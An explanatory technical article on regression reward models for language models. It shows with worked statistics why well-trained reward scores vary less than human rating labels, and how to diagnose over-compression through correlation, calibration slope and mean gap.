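# Reward-model scores at the extremes: what it means when predictions vary less than the labels

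## How a regression reward model is trained and how its scores are used

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a number, called the score, that represents the quality of the response. Developers of large language models need these scores because training and testing produce too many responses for people to grade. They pay people to rate a limited set, fit a model to the ratings, and use the model to score the rest.

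A regression reward model learns to predict the rating a response received. This rating, called the label, may come from human raters or a stronger model. The model's prediction, called the score, is on the same scale as the label. Scores nearly always cover a narrower range than labels. To judge whether this is a fault, we need to know how the model learned to give scores.

### Ratings and squared error

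*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) is a useful real example because Nvidia published the rating guidelines along with the data. Over 95% of the prompts come from ShareGPT, a site where ChatGPT users post their conversations. The researchers discarded the original answers and collected two new ones for each prompt, always from two different sources. Most sources were Nvidia's own models, and occasionally one was a human writer. The dataset contains 10,681 prompts and 21,362 responses.

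About 1,000 raters in the United States graded the responses for helpfulness on a scale from 0 to 4. A 4 means that the response is extremely helpful and fully in the spirit of the request. A 3 is mostly helpful with some room for improvement, a 2 helps in part but misses the overall goal, a 1 is borderline unhelpful, and a 0 is not useful at all. A small difference between responses can change the score by one point. In one example from the guidelines, the prompt includes a paragraph about a pop song and asks whether it contains any religious comments, yes or no. The answer "No" gets a 4, while a full sentence that gives the same correct answer gets a 3.

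At least three people rated each response. If their helpfulness ratings differed by more than two points, two more people rated it. The label is the average of the three ratings that agreed best, and it still contains some rater noise.

The model trained on these labels is an ordinary language model with one added layer. A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a long list of numbers for each one. Wang and colleagues fed the list for the token that ends the response into a linear layer, called the reward head, which multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results. The sum is the score. Their reward head produced five scores per response, for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up study by an overlapping Nvidia team, found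 that a model with only the helpfulness score did slightly better on a standard benchmark (93.0 against 92.4), so it is reasonable to think of a reward model as giving each response one score.

Training adjusts the weights to make the squared error as small as possible:

squared error = average of (score − label)²

If a response has the label 4, a score of 3 has a squared error of 1 and a score of 2 has a squared error of 4, so large misses affect training most. A model that gave every HelpSteer2 response the average helpfulness label would have a mean squared error of about 1.61. A real model's improvement on that figure measures how much it has learned about telling responses apart. Because the target is the rating itself, the head also learns the 0-to-4 scale, and its scores mostly stay inside it.

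More commonly, reward models are trained on comparisons, in which raters pick the better of two responses to the same prompt. The model learns scores under the Bradley–Terry rule, in which the chance that one response beats another depends only on the difference between their scores. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes this as the standard design and notes that the absolute values play no part. Adding 10 to every score for one prompt and subtracting 3 from every score for another would leave the model's fit to its training data unchanged, so a response that scores 4 on one prompt isn't necessarily better than one that scores 2 on another. The best such model in *HelpSteer2-Preference* gave scores from −33.50 to 2.654 on the benchmark's responses, and a response at −15 was equally likely to be preferred or rejected. There are no labels on this scale, so the question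 of whether scores vary less than labels doesn't apply.

### Four statistics

Comparing labels with scores takes four ordinary statistics, and an example with four responses is enough to show them.

| Response | Label | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 |
| B | 3 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 3 |
| D | 4 | 3 |

The mean is the average, which is 2.5 for both columns. The standard deviation measures how far values typically lie from the mean, and is the square root of the average squared distance from it. It is 1.12 for the labels and 0.5 for the scores.

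Correlation measures how closely the labels and scores follow a straight-line relationship, from −1 (one falls exactly in proportion as the other rises) through 0 (no straight-line relationship) to 1 (both rise exactly in proportion). It is the average product of each label's difference from the mean label and the matching score's difference from the mean score, divided by both standard deviations. Here it is about 0.45. Doubling every score would leave it unchanged, since correlation doesn't depend on the scale of the labels or scores.

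A conditional mean is an average within a group. The responses with a score of 2 have labels 1 and 3, so the mean label given a score of 2 is 2. The mean label given a score of 3 is 3. Squared-error training pushes the model's scores toward these averages. Suppose the model cannot tell A, labeled 1, from B, labeled 3, and has to give both the same score. A score of 2 misses each label by 1, for a total squared error of 2. A score of 3 matches B's label but misses A's by 2, for a total squared error of 4.

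The helpfulness labels in HelpSteer2 have a mean of 2.87 and a standard deviation of 1.27. One standard deviation above the mean is 4.14, above the top of the scale, so the labels cannot form a symmetrical bell curve. They cluster toward the high end and trail off toward 0. The spread also depends on which responses the raters saw. The first HelpSteer dataset used the same scale, but with one rater per response and a single model writing all the responses. Its mean was similar, at 2.79, but its standard deviation was only 0.98.

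### What people do with the scores

Developers put scores to use in several ways, and some of these depend on the actual number far more than others.

Best-of-n means generating n responses to one prompt and keeping the one with the highest score. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) used this method with 113 reward models and 16 responses per prompt. Only the order of the scores affects which response is kept. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) points out that multiplying every score by a positive constant changes the squared error but not the chosen response. *Whether or Where?* (2026) extends this to any rescaling that preserves the order. The HelpSteer2 team used a variant of best-of-n to make training data. They generated ten responses to each of 20,000 prompts and kept the highest-scored and the lowest-scored as a good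 and a bad example.

Pooled selection keeps the top-scoring fraction of a pool of responses, usually to many different prompts. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta counted a training sample as high quality if its reward-model score was in the top quarter. It also had a Llama model rate the samples, found that the two methods often disagreed, and kept samples that either one marked as high quality. Only the order of the scores still matters, but responses are now ranked across prompts, and a model can get that ranking wrong even when it ranks the answers to each single prompt well.

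An absolute cut-off compares each score with a fixed threshold. The *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) describes how Nvidia scored synthetic dialogues with a reward model trained on HelpSteer2 and discarded those below a threshold. *FineInstructions* (2026) reports keeping only the question-and-answer pairs that a small judge model rated 4 or higher out of 5. That judge rates pairs against a written rubric and has no regression head, but the cut-off works the same way. *HelpSteer2-Preference* recommends regression models for absolute cut-offs, on the grounds that pairwise-trained models allow only relative filtering, such as keeping the best of ten responses to a prompt.

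*Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) assumes the Bradley–Terry rule for its image reward models but still describes their scores as absolute and suitable for thresholds. Such a model can score a single image, but that doesn't make its scores comparable across prompts. The argument about adding a different constant to the scores for each prompt applies to images as much as to text.

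Scores are also used in reinforcement learning, which trains a language model to produce responses that score higher. How much the scale of the scores matters depends on the training method. For HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues combined the helpfulness, correctness and coherence scores into one number, subtracted its mean over the HelpSteer2 responses and divided by its standard deviation, which cancels any uniform shift or compression of that number. The Nemotron-4 team also used reward-aware preference optimisation, which trains a model to match the size of the score gap between two responses. They fixed the multiplier on that gap at 1, so if every gap shrank by a third, the targets would too.

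### A model with narrow scores

In this example, a developer trains a regression reward model on ratings like those in HelpSteer2, then checks it on rated responses held out from training. The model and its figures are invented, but the label figures come from HelpSteer2.

| | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | 2.87 | 1.27 |
| Scores | 2.80 | 0.85 |

The means differ by only 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 4, but the standard deviation of the scores is about two-thirds that of the labels.

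Because the model's scores vary less than the raters' labels, its top scores can seem too low. This would matter most to a developer who uses an absolute cut-off. A threshold of 3.5 is half a standard deviation above the mean of the labels but 0.8 standard deviations above the mean of the scores, so good responses seem likely to fail when they should pass. The obvious fix would seem to be multiplying each score's distance from the mean by about 1.5, so that the scores spread as widely as the labels.

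Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) reason this way in *RewardVerse*. They studied models that grade generated videos from 1 to 5, and compared the distribution of the grades with human ratings of 240 videos. They call a narrow distribution "score-range collapse" and treat it as a defect. Adding a written rubric raised the standard deviation of scores from 0.258 to 0.471 for one open model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and lowered it from 1.500 to 1.158 for Google's Gemini-3.1-Pro. They count both changes as progress, the second because it brought the spread closer to that of the human ratings. Part of their complaint is sound. Even with the rubric, two-thirds of the pairs they compared were tied when the Qwen model wrote out its scores as text, and a developer can't rank tied videos. Their starting models were also general-purpose instruction-following models that had not been trained on ratings with squared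 error, so their narrow scores may well have a different cause. Using the human spread as the target still needs an argument, and the developer with the invented model is about to use the same target.

Leaderboards will not settle the question, because the usual benchmarks test whether a model ranks responses to the same prompt correctly. RewardBench counts how often the preferred response of a pair gets the higher score, and *RightDiff* (2026) still reports that figure, along with a similar one from RM-Bench, a harder test. *RMGAP* (2026) measures accuracy on pairs, accuracy at picking the best of four, and whether the ranking stays correct when the prompt is reworded. On RewardBench, the pairwise-trained model with scores from −33.50 to 2.654 reached 94.1, and the regression model with scores roughly between 0 and 4 reached 93.0.

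*RewardBench 2* comes closest to testing the size of scores. Most of its prompts require a model to pick the one correct response out of four, but 102 of the 1,865 have several right answers, such as naming a color of the rainbow. For these, Malik and colleagues also check whether the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the gap among the right ones. Stretching every score by the same factor stretches both gaps by that factor, so the invented model would get the same result on this test, and on all the others, before and after the repair.

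## How to read a gap in the mean and a gap in the standard deviation

A good model's scores vary less than the labels do, so the developer's plan to stretch the scores doesn't make sense. A short derivation gives the expected size of this gap.

The mean gap is the average score minus the average label on the same items, which is 2.80 − 2.87 = −0.07 for the invented model. The spread ratio is the standard deviation of the scores divided by that of the labels, which is 0.85 / 1.27 = 0.67 for the same model.

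### Why the best predictor varies less than the labels

The derivation uses variance, the square of the standard deviation, because the variances within and between groups add up to the total variance, unlike standard deviations. In the earlier table, responses A and B have labels 1 and 3 and a score of 2, while C and D have labels 2 and 4 and a score of 3. The variance of the four labels is 1.25, which is the sum of the variance within the two score groups and the variance between them. Every label is 1 away from its group's mean, so the variance within groups is 1. The group means, 2 and 3, are each 0.5 from the overall mean, so the variance between groups is 0.25.

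They always do, however one groups the items. This is the law of total variance:

label variance = average variance within groups + variance of the group means

To see why, split each label's distance from the overall mean into two steps, one from the label to its group's mean and one from there to the overall mean. The squared distance is the sum of the two squared steps plus twice their product. Within a group, the second step is the same for every item and the first steps average to zero, so the products cancel and leave the two squares. *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) illustrates the law of total variance with stars. The total variance in their mass is the average variance among stars of equal brightness plus the variance in average mass from one brightness to the next.

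The finest possible groups put two ratings together only if they are for the same response to the same prompt. A model that reads only the text can't separate these ratings any further. Ratings within a group can still differ because raters disagree. A response that three people rated 4, 4 and 3 has a label of 3.67, but three other people's ratings might have averaged 3.33.

A model does best by giving each group its mean label. Delong and Wüthrich (2026) set out the general result in *Measures of predictive accuracy, miscalibration and discrimination*, which is that only the conditional mean has the lowest expected squared error. The variance of the best possible scores is therefore the last term of the law of total variance, and it is smaller than the label variance by the average variance within groups. The two variances would be equal only if the text of a response determined its rating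 exactly.

A real model also fails to tell apart many responses that differ in quality. Its groups are therefore larger and contain more of the label variance, so its scores should vary even less.

A model is calibrated if, for every s, the items it scores s have an average label of s. *Uncertainty quantification for expectation-calibrated predictions* (2026) proves that the scores of any such model can't have a higher variance than the labels. The proof uses the fact that, in any group of items, the square of the average label is no larger than the average of the squared labels. Each calibrated score is the average label of the items with that score, so the mean square of the scores can't exceed that of the labels. Since the scores and labels have the same mean, the variance of the scores can't exceed that of the labels either.

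### The spread ratio should equal the correlation

For a calibrated model, the correlation r between scores and labels fixes how much narrower the scores should be. The calculation of r starts from the average product of the score's and the label's distances from their means. Among items with the same score, the score's distance is constant and the label's distance equals it on average, because the average label is the score. The average product is therefore the score's squared distance, averaged over all items, which is the score variance. Dividing it by both standard deviations gives

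r = score variance / (score SD × label SD) = score SD / label SD

and the right-hand side is the spread ratio. In the four-response example the ratio is 0.5 / 1.12 = 0.45, the same as the correlation. The benchmark for a spread ratio is r, and it reaches 1 only for a model that predicts every label perfectly.

Tyralis and Papacharalampous (2026), in *Kling-Gupta linear regression*, describe the same relation for ordinary linear regression. On the data used for fitting, the predictions have exactly the mean of the outcomes and r times their standard deviation. A neural network need not satisfy this relation, and new data can differ from the training data, so a developer has to check whether it holds.

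Many hydrologists treat the same narrowing as a fault. In *Improving Model Performance by Adapting the KGE Metric*, Jawad, Gupta and colleagues (2026) return to a 2009 analysis in which Gupta and others found that river models fitted by mean squared error tend to understate how much the flow varies, so their flood peaks are too low. The 2009 remedy was the Kling–Gupta efficiency, a measure of fit that penalizes any spread ratio other than 1. That suits someone who needs a simulated river with realistic floods. But a developer who reads a score as the rating to expect for a particular response wants the smallest error on that response, and Tyralis and Papacharalampous prove that a linear model can't have both the smallest error and the best Kling–Gupta efficiency.

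The benchmark also assumes that scores and labels are on the same scale. *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (2026) tests three published reward models against human ratings of summaries. One of them, ArmoRM, produces scores with a standard deviation of 0.022. Dividing that by the standard deviation of the ratings would only show that ArmoRM's scores are in small units.

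### Three parts of the squared error

A model's mean squared error splits into parts that show how much a wrong mean and a wrong spread cost. It equals the squared mean gap plus the variance of the differences between scores and labels. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives the usual formula for that variance, which in the present terms is

score variance + label variance − 2 × r × score SD × label SD

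Adding and subtracting r² × label variance turns three of the terms into a perfect square, and the result is

mean squared error = (mean gap)² + (score SD − r × label SD)² + (1 − r²) × label variance

The squared mean gap is the error from scores that are too high or too low overall. The middle term is the error from a spread that is too wide or too narrow for the model's accuracy, and it is zero when the score SD is r times the label SD. The last term is the error that remains after the best possible shift and stretch of the scores. It contains the rater noise and every difference in quality that the scores don't capture, so only a better model or cleaner labels can reduce it. In the four-response example, the first two terms are 0 and the last is 0.8 × 1.25 = 1, which matches the mean squared error because every score misses its label by 1.

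The same error can be arranged in a way that invites the wrong conclusion. Yan, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Correlation Plateau*, write it as

(mean gap)² + (score SD − label SD)² + 2 × score SD × label SD × (1 − r)

They label the middle term "std matching" and describe training as driving the standard deviation (SD) of the scores toward that of the labels. The algebra is correct, but as the score SD rises toward the label SD, the middle term shrinks and the last term grows. The total is therefore lowest when the score SD equals r × the label SD, before it reaches the label SD.

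The calibration slope condenses the middle term into one number. It is the slope of the straight line that best predicts labels from scores:

calibration slope = r × label SD / score SD = r / spread ratio

*Designing for Prediction* (2026) credits the slope to a 1983 paper by Copas and computes it on held-out data, which matters because a model can look better calibrated on its training items. A slope of 1 means that a response scored one point higher has a label one point higher on average. If the slope is above 1, the scores are over-compressed, because a one-point difference in score corresponds to an average difference of more than one point in the label. If it is below 1, the scores are over-spread.

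Mincer and Zarnowitz (1969), in *The Evaluation of Economic Forecasts*, split squared error into the same three parts, writing the middle one as (1 − slope)² × forecast variance. One set of forecasts of US gross national product for 1953 to 1963 averaged $459.9 billion, close to the actual $458.1 billion, but its standard deviation was 82.3 against an actual 76.4. The squared correlation between forecasts and outcomes was 0.995. Dividing r by the ratio of the forecast standard deviation to the actual one gives a slope of 0.93, in line with the 0.925 they got by fitting the line. The mean gap accounted for under 5% of the squared error and the excess spread for 55%.

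Papers often report R² instead, which is 1 minus the mean squared error divided by the label variance. Dividing the identity by the label variance gives

R² = r² − (spread ratio − r)² − (mean gap / label SD)²

The software package climpred, which checks climate predictions, computes this as Murphy's skill score. R² can never be higher than the squared correlation, r², and the difference between them comes from predictions having the wrong mean or the wrong spread. That difference can be large. In *Cell-Type-Specific Expression Is Hard to Predict from Bulk* (2026), a study of predicting gene activity, predictions converted back from a logarithmic scale had a median R² of −0.012 and a median r² of 0.232. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* advises readers to take a published R² as r², which is safe only if the model was calibrated.

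### The same standard deviations with three correlations

The developer's table gives only means and standard deviations, and three models with quite different faults could have produced it.

| Correlation r | Score SD the model should have | Calibration slope | Mean squared error | Score at which the average label is 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.67 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 3.43 |
| 0.80 | 1.02 | 1.20 | 0.61 | 3.33 |
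| 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 1.26 | 3.64 |

With r = 0.67, the spread is exactly right. The scores are 0.07 too low on average but otherwise calibrated, so the developer who planned to stretch them only needs to correct the mean.

With r = 0.80, the scores are over-compressed. The model ranks responses well enough to justify a standard deviation of 1.02, but its scores have a standard deviation of only 0.85. It is still the most accurate of the three by a wide margin, because the compression adds just 0.03 to its squared error. A calibrated model isn't necessarily a good one, since a model that gave every response the average label would also be calibrated.

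The r = 0.50 row is the most likely to mislead. The scores vary much less than the labels but still too much, because for a model this inaccurate their standard deviation should be at most 0.64. The high scores are too high and the low scores too low, so stretching them would make both errors worse.

The last column shows what this does to an absolute cut-off. A developer who wants the responses at the cut-off to have an average label of 3.5 should lower it from 3.5 to 3.43 or 3.33 for the first two models. For the one with r = 0.50 the cut-off has to go up, to 3.64. (The column assumes that a straight line describes the relation between scores and labels.)

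The two standard deviations alone don't show whether a grader's scores vary too little, so anyone who reports them should also report r, the correlation between the scores and the labels. For example, one of the video graders that Tang and colleagues studied has a standard deviation of 0.471. Whether that is too narrow depends on r, and raising it is an improvement only until it reaches r times the standard deviation of the human ratings.

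### Where a mean gap comes from

A calibrated model's average score equals the average label, however accurate the model is. A gap in the mean larger than sampling error therefore has some other cause, which may lie outside the model.

One possible cause of a gap in the mean is the bias term, a constant that many regression models add to the weighted sum in their last step. At the exact minimum of the squared error on the training data, the errors sum to zero, because otherwise a small shift of the constant would reduce the squared error. Igel and Oehmcke (2022) point out in *Remember to Correct the Bias When Using Deep Learning for Regression!* that large networks rarely finish training at that minimum. Developers stop early to save time, they keep whichever version did best on validation data, and each update uses a small random batch of examples, so the constant never quite settles.

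Their first experiment used 36,733 hourly records from a gas turbine. They trained a small neural network on 21,733 of the records to predict carbon monoxide emissions from 11 sensor measurements, tested it on the other 15,000, and repeated this ten times with new random splits. On the test records the network had an R² of 0.72, against 0.57 for plain linear regression. But when they summed the predictions to estimate total emissions, the network was off by 2.21% on average and linear regression by 0.49%. Shifting every prediction by the network's average error on the data used to build it cut the error in the total to 0.34% and left R² at 0.72.

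In the second, larger experiment, an image network learned to predict how much forest each of 89,350 satellite images of Denmark contained. It reached an R² of 0.977 on 25,529 test images. Its estimate of the total was off by 0.86%, compared with 0.96% from giving every image the training average. After the shift, the network's error was 0.34%.

The invented reward model's gap in the mean is 2.4% of the average label, about the size Igel and Oehmcke found in the turbine network, so ordinary training could explain it. Adding the average of (label − score) to every score corrects the gap, whether or not the model has its own bias term. Igel and Oehmcke suggest estimating that average from all the data used to build the model, since fitting one constant is unlikely to cause overfitting. For a large language model that may have nearly memorised 20,000 ratings, held-out items seem safer, because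 its errors on the training items may be unusually small.

Adding 0.07 to each score would lower the invented model's squared error by about 0.005 without changing the order of the responses. The shift therefore matters mainly when scores are compared with an absolute cut-off or averaged to estimate the quality of a whole dataset, since averaging over more items doesn't remove the offset.

A change in the mix of items can produce a gap in the mean even when the model stays the same. Suppose the model overrates answers to coding questions by 0.3 and underrates all others by 0.1. If a quarter of the training items are coding questions, the errors cancel and the mean gap is 0. On a test set where half the items are coding questions, the gap is +0.10. Subtracting 0.10 from every score would correct the average for that test set but leave the scores for both kinds of question wrong, so the developer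 should compute the mean gap for each kind separately.

A change of raters can also change the gap in the mean. If the new group is stricter by half a point, the gap grows by half a point even though the model and the responses are the same. The developer can check for this by having the new group rate some items that the first group already rated and comparing the labels. If they differ, the developer should decide whose scale the cut-off refers to before correcting anything. The same check is needed when a stronger model replaces human raters as the source of labels.

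### What a mean gap of zero can hide

Delong and Wüthrich give an example with labels whose true averages are spread evenly from 0 to 1. A predictor that moves every value halfway to the middle gives predictions from 0.25 to 0.75. Its mean is exactly right because it is 0.25 too low at the top and 0.25 too high at the bottom, and the errors cancel.

The same thing happens to the invented model after the developer adds 0.07 to its scores, which makes the mean gap 0 whatever the value of r. A response one standard deviation above the mean now has a score of 3.72. If r is 0.80, such responses have an average label of 3.89, so the score is 0.17 too low, and one standard deviation below the mean it is 0.17 too high. If r is 0.50, the average label at 3.72 is 3.51, so the score is 0.21 too high for the responses that a developer would select, and one standard deviation below the mean it is 0.21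 too low.

The calibration slope catches these two errors because they grow steadily with distance from the mean, but it can miss an error that follows a curve. Delong and Wüthrich also describe a predictor that is too high at both ends and too low in the middle. If its largest error is 0.1, its mean is exactly right and its slope is 0.94, which most people would accept. Yet items with a true average of 1 get a prediction of 1.1. The slope summarizes the whole range of scores, and the top 1 percent of items has little influence on it.

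### Sampling error

All of these numbers come from a limited set of rated items and would differ on another set. Mincer and Zarnowitz warned that even a forecaster with no bias and a true slope of 1 will show a mean gap and a slope other than 1 in any finite sample. The standard error measures how much a statistic typically varies from sample to sample, and the true value usually lies within about two standard errors of the estimate. In the standard formulas below, n is the number of rated items. The formulas for the standard deviations, the ratio and the correlation assume roughly bell-shaped data.

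| Statistic | Standard error | Invented model, r = 0.67, n = 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean gap | SD of (score − label) / √n | −0.07 ± 0.047 |
| Score SD | score SD / √(2n) | 0.85 ± 0.030 |
| Label SD | label SD / √(2n) | 1.27 ± 0.045 |
| Spread ratio | ratio × √((1 − r²) / n) | 0.67 ± 0.025 |
| Correlation | (1 − r²) / √n | 0.67 ± 0.028 |
| Calibration slope | √((1 − r²) / n) / ratio | 1.00 ± 0.055 |

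With 400 items, the mean gap of −0.07 is only one and a half standard errors from 0, so it may be due to chance. The developer would need about 700 items for a gap of that size to be about two standard errors from 0. A mean gap of half a point on the same 400 items would be more than ten standard errors from 0, too far for chance to be a plausible explanation.

The slope is harder to estimate precisely than the spread ratio because it also depends on r. With 400 items, its standard error is between 0.04 and 0.07 for the three versions of the invented model, which is small enough to distinguish slopes of 0.75, 1.00 and 1.20. With 100 items, the standard errors double, and a slope of 0.75 or 1.20 is only about two standard errors from 1.

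Ratings like those in HelpSteer2 break two assumptions behind the table. They don't form a bell curve, and the errors on the two responses to each prompt are probably related, so 400 responses to 200 prompts hold less information than 400 unrelated ones. The bootstrap handles both problems. The developer randomly draws as many prompts as the test set contains, allowing repeats, keeps both responses to each, and recomputes the mean gap, the spread ratio, r and the slope. After a thousand or more rounds, the middle 95% of the results for each statistic gives its interval.

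## Why scores bunch toward the middle

Some causes of narrow scores lower r and the spread ratio together, which leaves the calibration slope at 1. These scores need no correction, although a better model might give wider ones. Other causes over-compress the scores, pulling them closer to the mean than r justifies, and this pushes the slope above 1. Most models have several causes at once, and the slope reflects only their combined effect.

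### Information the model lacks

Suppose half of a set of short biographies give the wrong date of birth and are labeled 1, while the others give the right date and are labeled 4. The labels have a standard deviation of 1.5. A model that can't check dates has to score every biography alike, and squared-error training brings that score to 2.5, so its scores have no spread. It is still calibrated, because the labels of the biographies it scores 2.5 average 2.5. A better model might catch half of the wrong dates and score those biographies 1. Two-thirds of the remaining biographies have the right date, so their labels average 3, and the model scores them 3. The standard deviation of the scores rises to 0.87, and the model is still calibrated.

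The example is close to real ratings. Wang and colleagues report a correlation of 0.94 between correctness and helpfulness ratings in HelpSteer2, so a response with a factual error tends to lose most of its helpfulness rating too. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (Satopää and Ungar, 2015) gives the general rule that adding information to a calibrated forecast of any quantity never lowers the forecast's variance.

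Some of the information that determines a label isn't in the text the reward model scores. HelpSteer2's raters graded the two responses to a prompt one after the other, partly so that a much better response would get a much higher rating. The rating of one response can therefore depend on the other, and the model could predict that part of the label only if it received both.

### Rater noise

Label reliability is the share of label variance that comes from real differences between items rather than rater noise. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) estimates the reliability of a single HelpSteer2 rater at 0.62 by comparing one rater with the others who graded the same response.

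Averaging several raters makes the label more reliable. If a single rating has a variance of 1, then 0.62 of that is real and 0.38 is noise. The average of three independent ratings keeps the real part and divides the noise variance by three, to 0.127. The reliability of the average is 0.62 / (0.62 + 0.127) = 0.83. The Spearman–Brown formula does the same calculation for any number of raters, k:

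reliability of the average = k × single reliability / (1 + (k − 1) × single reliability)

A perfect predictor would give each response the average rating from an unlimited number of raters. Its scores would have 0.83 of the labels' variance, so its spread ratio would be √0.83, or 0.91. HelpSteer2's labels have a standard deviation of 1.27, so the perfect scores would have a standard deviation of 1.16.

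Noise of this kind leaves a model calibrated, because it averages out among responses with the same score. It also lowers r as much as it lowers the spread ratio, since both are 0.91 for the perfect predictor. A developer who compares the spread ratio with r has therefore already allowed for the noise and shouldn't correct for it again. In the invented model, the score variance is 0.89 below the label variance, and rater noise accounts for only about 0.27 of that gap.

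The figure of 0.91 depends on which ratings go into the estimate.

| Ratings used | One rater | Average of three | Spread ratio of a perfect predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| All raters | 0.48 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| One rater against the others | 0.62 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| Only the three ratings kept for each response | 0.78 | 0.91 | 0.95 |

The last row is higher because Nvidia and its contractor filtered out disagreement. Wang and colleagues measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and penalizes large differences most. For helpfulness, kappa rose from 0.465 to 0.706 after the contractor clarified the guidelines, removed unreliable raters and kept only the three ratings that agreed best for each response. It reached 0.791 after the team also dropped responses whose remaining ratings still differed by more than two points, about 10% of the samples. In all, the filtering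 discarded about half of the ratings.

Some of that gain is real, since careless ratings are noise. But keeping only the ratings that agree also hides noise. Suppose three raters give a response 4, 4 and 1, which is far enough apart to bring in two more raters. If the new ratings are 1 and 3, the three that agree best are 4, 4 and 3, and the label rounds to 4. If they are 1 and 2, the best three are 1, 1 and 2, and the label rounds to 1. The ratings that are kept agree closely in both cases, but the label depends on who the last two raters were. A ceiling of 0.95 is therefore probably too high, and even 0.91 is approximate, because the formula assumes three independent raters. The safest estimate would come from having a new panel rate some of the same responses and keeping all of its ratings.

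### The ends of the scale

On a scale from 0 to 4, a group of responses can have an average label of 4 only if every label in the group is 4. Suppose that among responses with certain features, 70% are labeled 4, 20% are labeled 3 and 10% are labeled 2. The right score for all of them is 3.6, even though most are labeled 4. Doubt about a response at either end of the scale can only move its score toward the middle.

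Few responses are certain to be labelled 4 when raters take off a point for something as small as an unnecessary sentence. A calibrated model may then never score a response 4, and a developer who sets the cut-off there will keep nothing. Such a model is still calibrated, because the responses it scores 3.6 do average 3.6. The reward head outputs a weighted sum with no upper limit, so a model can score a response 4.2, which is always too high because no label is above 4.

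### Weight decay, early stopping and frozen models

Developers often restrain a model in training so that it doesn't memorize the noise in a small set of ratings. Weight decay does this by pulling the model's weights toward zero. If a reward head has a single input with variance v and covariance c with the label, the weight with the smallest squared error is c / v. Adding a penalty of λ × weight² changes it to c / (v + λ). This shrinks the scores toward the mean without changing their order or r, and the calibration slope rises from 1 to 1 + λ / v. With v = 1 and λ = 0.2, the slope is 1.2, as in the version of the invented model with r = 0.80. A head with many inputs shrinks most along the directions in which the inputs vary least, so faint signs of quality lose more of their influence than obvious ones.

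Early stopping can have the same result. A new reward head often starts with weights near zero and gives nearly every response the same score. Training then moves the weights toward their best values in small steps. If it stops five-sixths of the way there, the scores have five-sixths of the spread they should have, and the slope is again 1.2.

Wang and colleagues trained for two passes through the data and kept the versions with the lowest loss on held-out ratings. That protects against stopping far too soon, but only weakly against mild compression. At r = 0.80, a slope of 1.2 adds only 0.03 to a squared error of 0.58, so the version with the lowest loss can easily be one that ranks slightly better but has a worse slope.

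A model trained with either technique is not necessarily over-compressed. Without regularization, a model learns some of the noise in its training labels, so its scores on new responses vary partly for reasons unrelated to quality, which brings the slope below 1. Moderate weight decay may bring it back to 1.

A frozen backbone is a language model that stays unchanged while the developer trains a reward head on top of it. The head can use only what the model already represents, so freezing the backbone mainly has the same effect as missing information. A head fitted by plain least squares would be calibrated on its training data. But a head with thousands of inputs and only a few thousand ratings to learn from usually needs a heavy penalty, which compresses its scores.

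Zhang, Elluri and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*, give an example of how much freezing can increase error. They trained an image model to grade clock drawings, a common screening test for cognitive impairment, from 0 to 5. On 597 test drawings, its root mean squared error was 1.59 with the backbone frozen and 0.93 with all weights trained. The drawings' labels have a standard deviation of about 1.70, so the frozen model was barely better than giving every drawing the average grade. The errors alone don't show how much of the difference between the two models came from missing information, a wrong mean or over-compression.

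### Too few extreme labels

When few training items have very high or very low labels, a model trained with squared error rarely predicts such values. In 2021, researchers working on tasks such as estimating age from a photograph began calling this problem deep imbalanced regression. Their remedies included giving rare labels more weight and supplementing them with information from neighboring labels. In 2022, another group proposed Balanced MSE, a loss function that adjusts for the distribution of training labels and is aimed at making predictions suit items whose labels are evenly spread.

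Whether rare extremes are a fault depends on where the model will be used. Suppose the labels have a standard deviation of 1 and the model's only evidence is a clue equal to the label plus an independent error, also with a standard deviation of 1. The best score moves from the mean by only part of the clue's distance from it:

multiplier = label variance / (label variance + error variance) = 1 / (1 + 1) = 0.5

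The model is calibrated on items with the same mix of labels as its training set. In a set with enough extreme labels to raise the standard deviation of the labels to 2, the best multiplier would be 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8. The model still uses 0.5, so its slope on that set is 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6 and its scores are heavily over-compressed. Conversely, a model trained on the wider set and used on the ordinary one has a slope of 0.5 / 0.8, or about 0.63, and its highest scores are too high.

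A model will likely have a different slope on a test set with equal numbers of items at each rating than on ordinary responses. If a calibrated model will select from ordinary responses, balancing the training loss could spread its scores too far. A shortage of extreme labels does cause trouble on ordinary responses when the model has seen too few terrible or excellent examples to learn what distinguishes them. It then scores such responses close to the mediocre ones they resemble, and weight decay makes this worse.

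### Averaging several models

Developers often average the scores of several reward models because the average is usually more accurate than any one of them. But the average is over-compressed, even if every model is calibrated. In one example, a response gets the label 4 if its facts are right and it answers the question, 2 if only one of these is true, and 0 if neither is. The four combinations are equally common. Model A detects only whether the facts are right, and model B only whether the response answers the question.

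| Facts right | Answers the question | Label | Model A | Model B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Yes | No | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| No | Yes | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| No | No | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Each model is calibrated. For example, the responses that model A scores 3 have labels 4 and 2, which average 3. Averaging the models' scores ranks the responses perfectly and reduces the mean squared error from 1 to 0.5. But responses with an average score of 3 have the label 4, and those with an average score of 1 have the label 0, so the calibration slope is 2, meaning the label rises 2 points for each point of average score.

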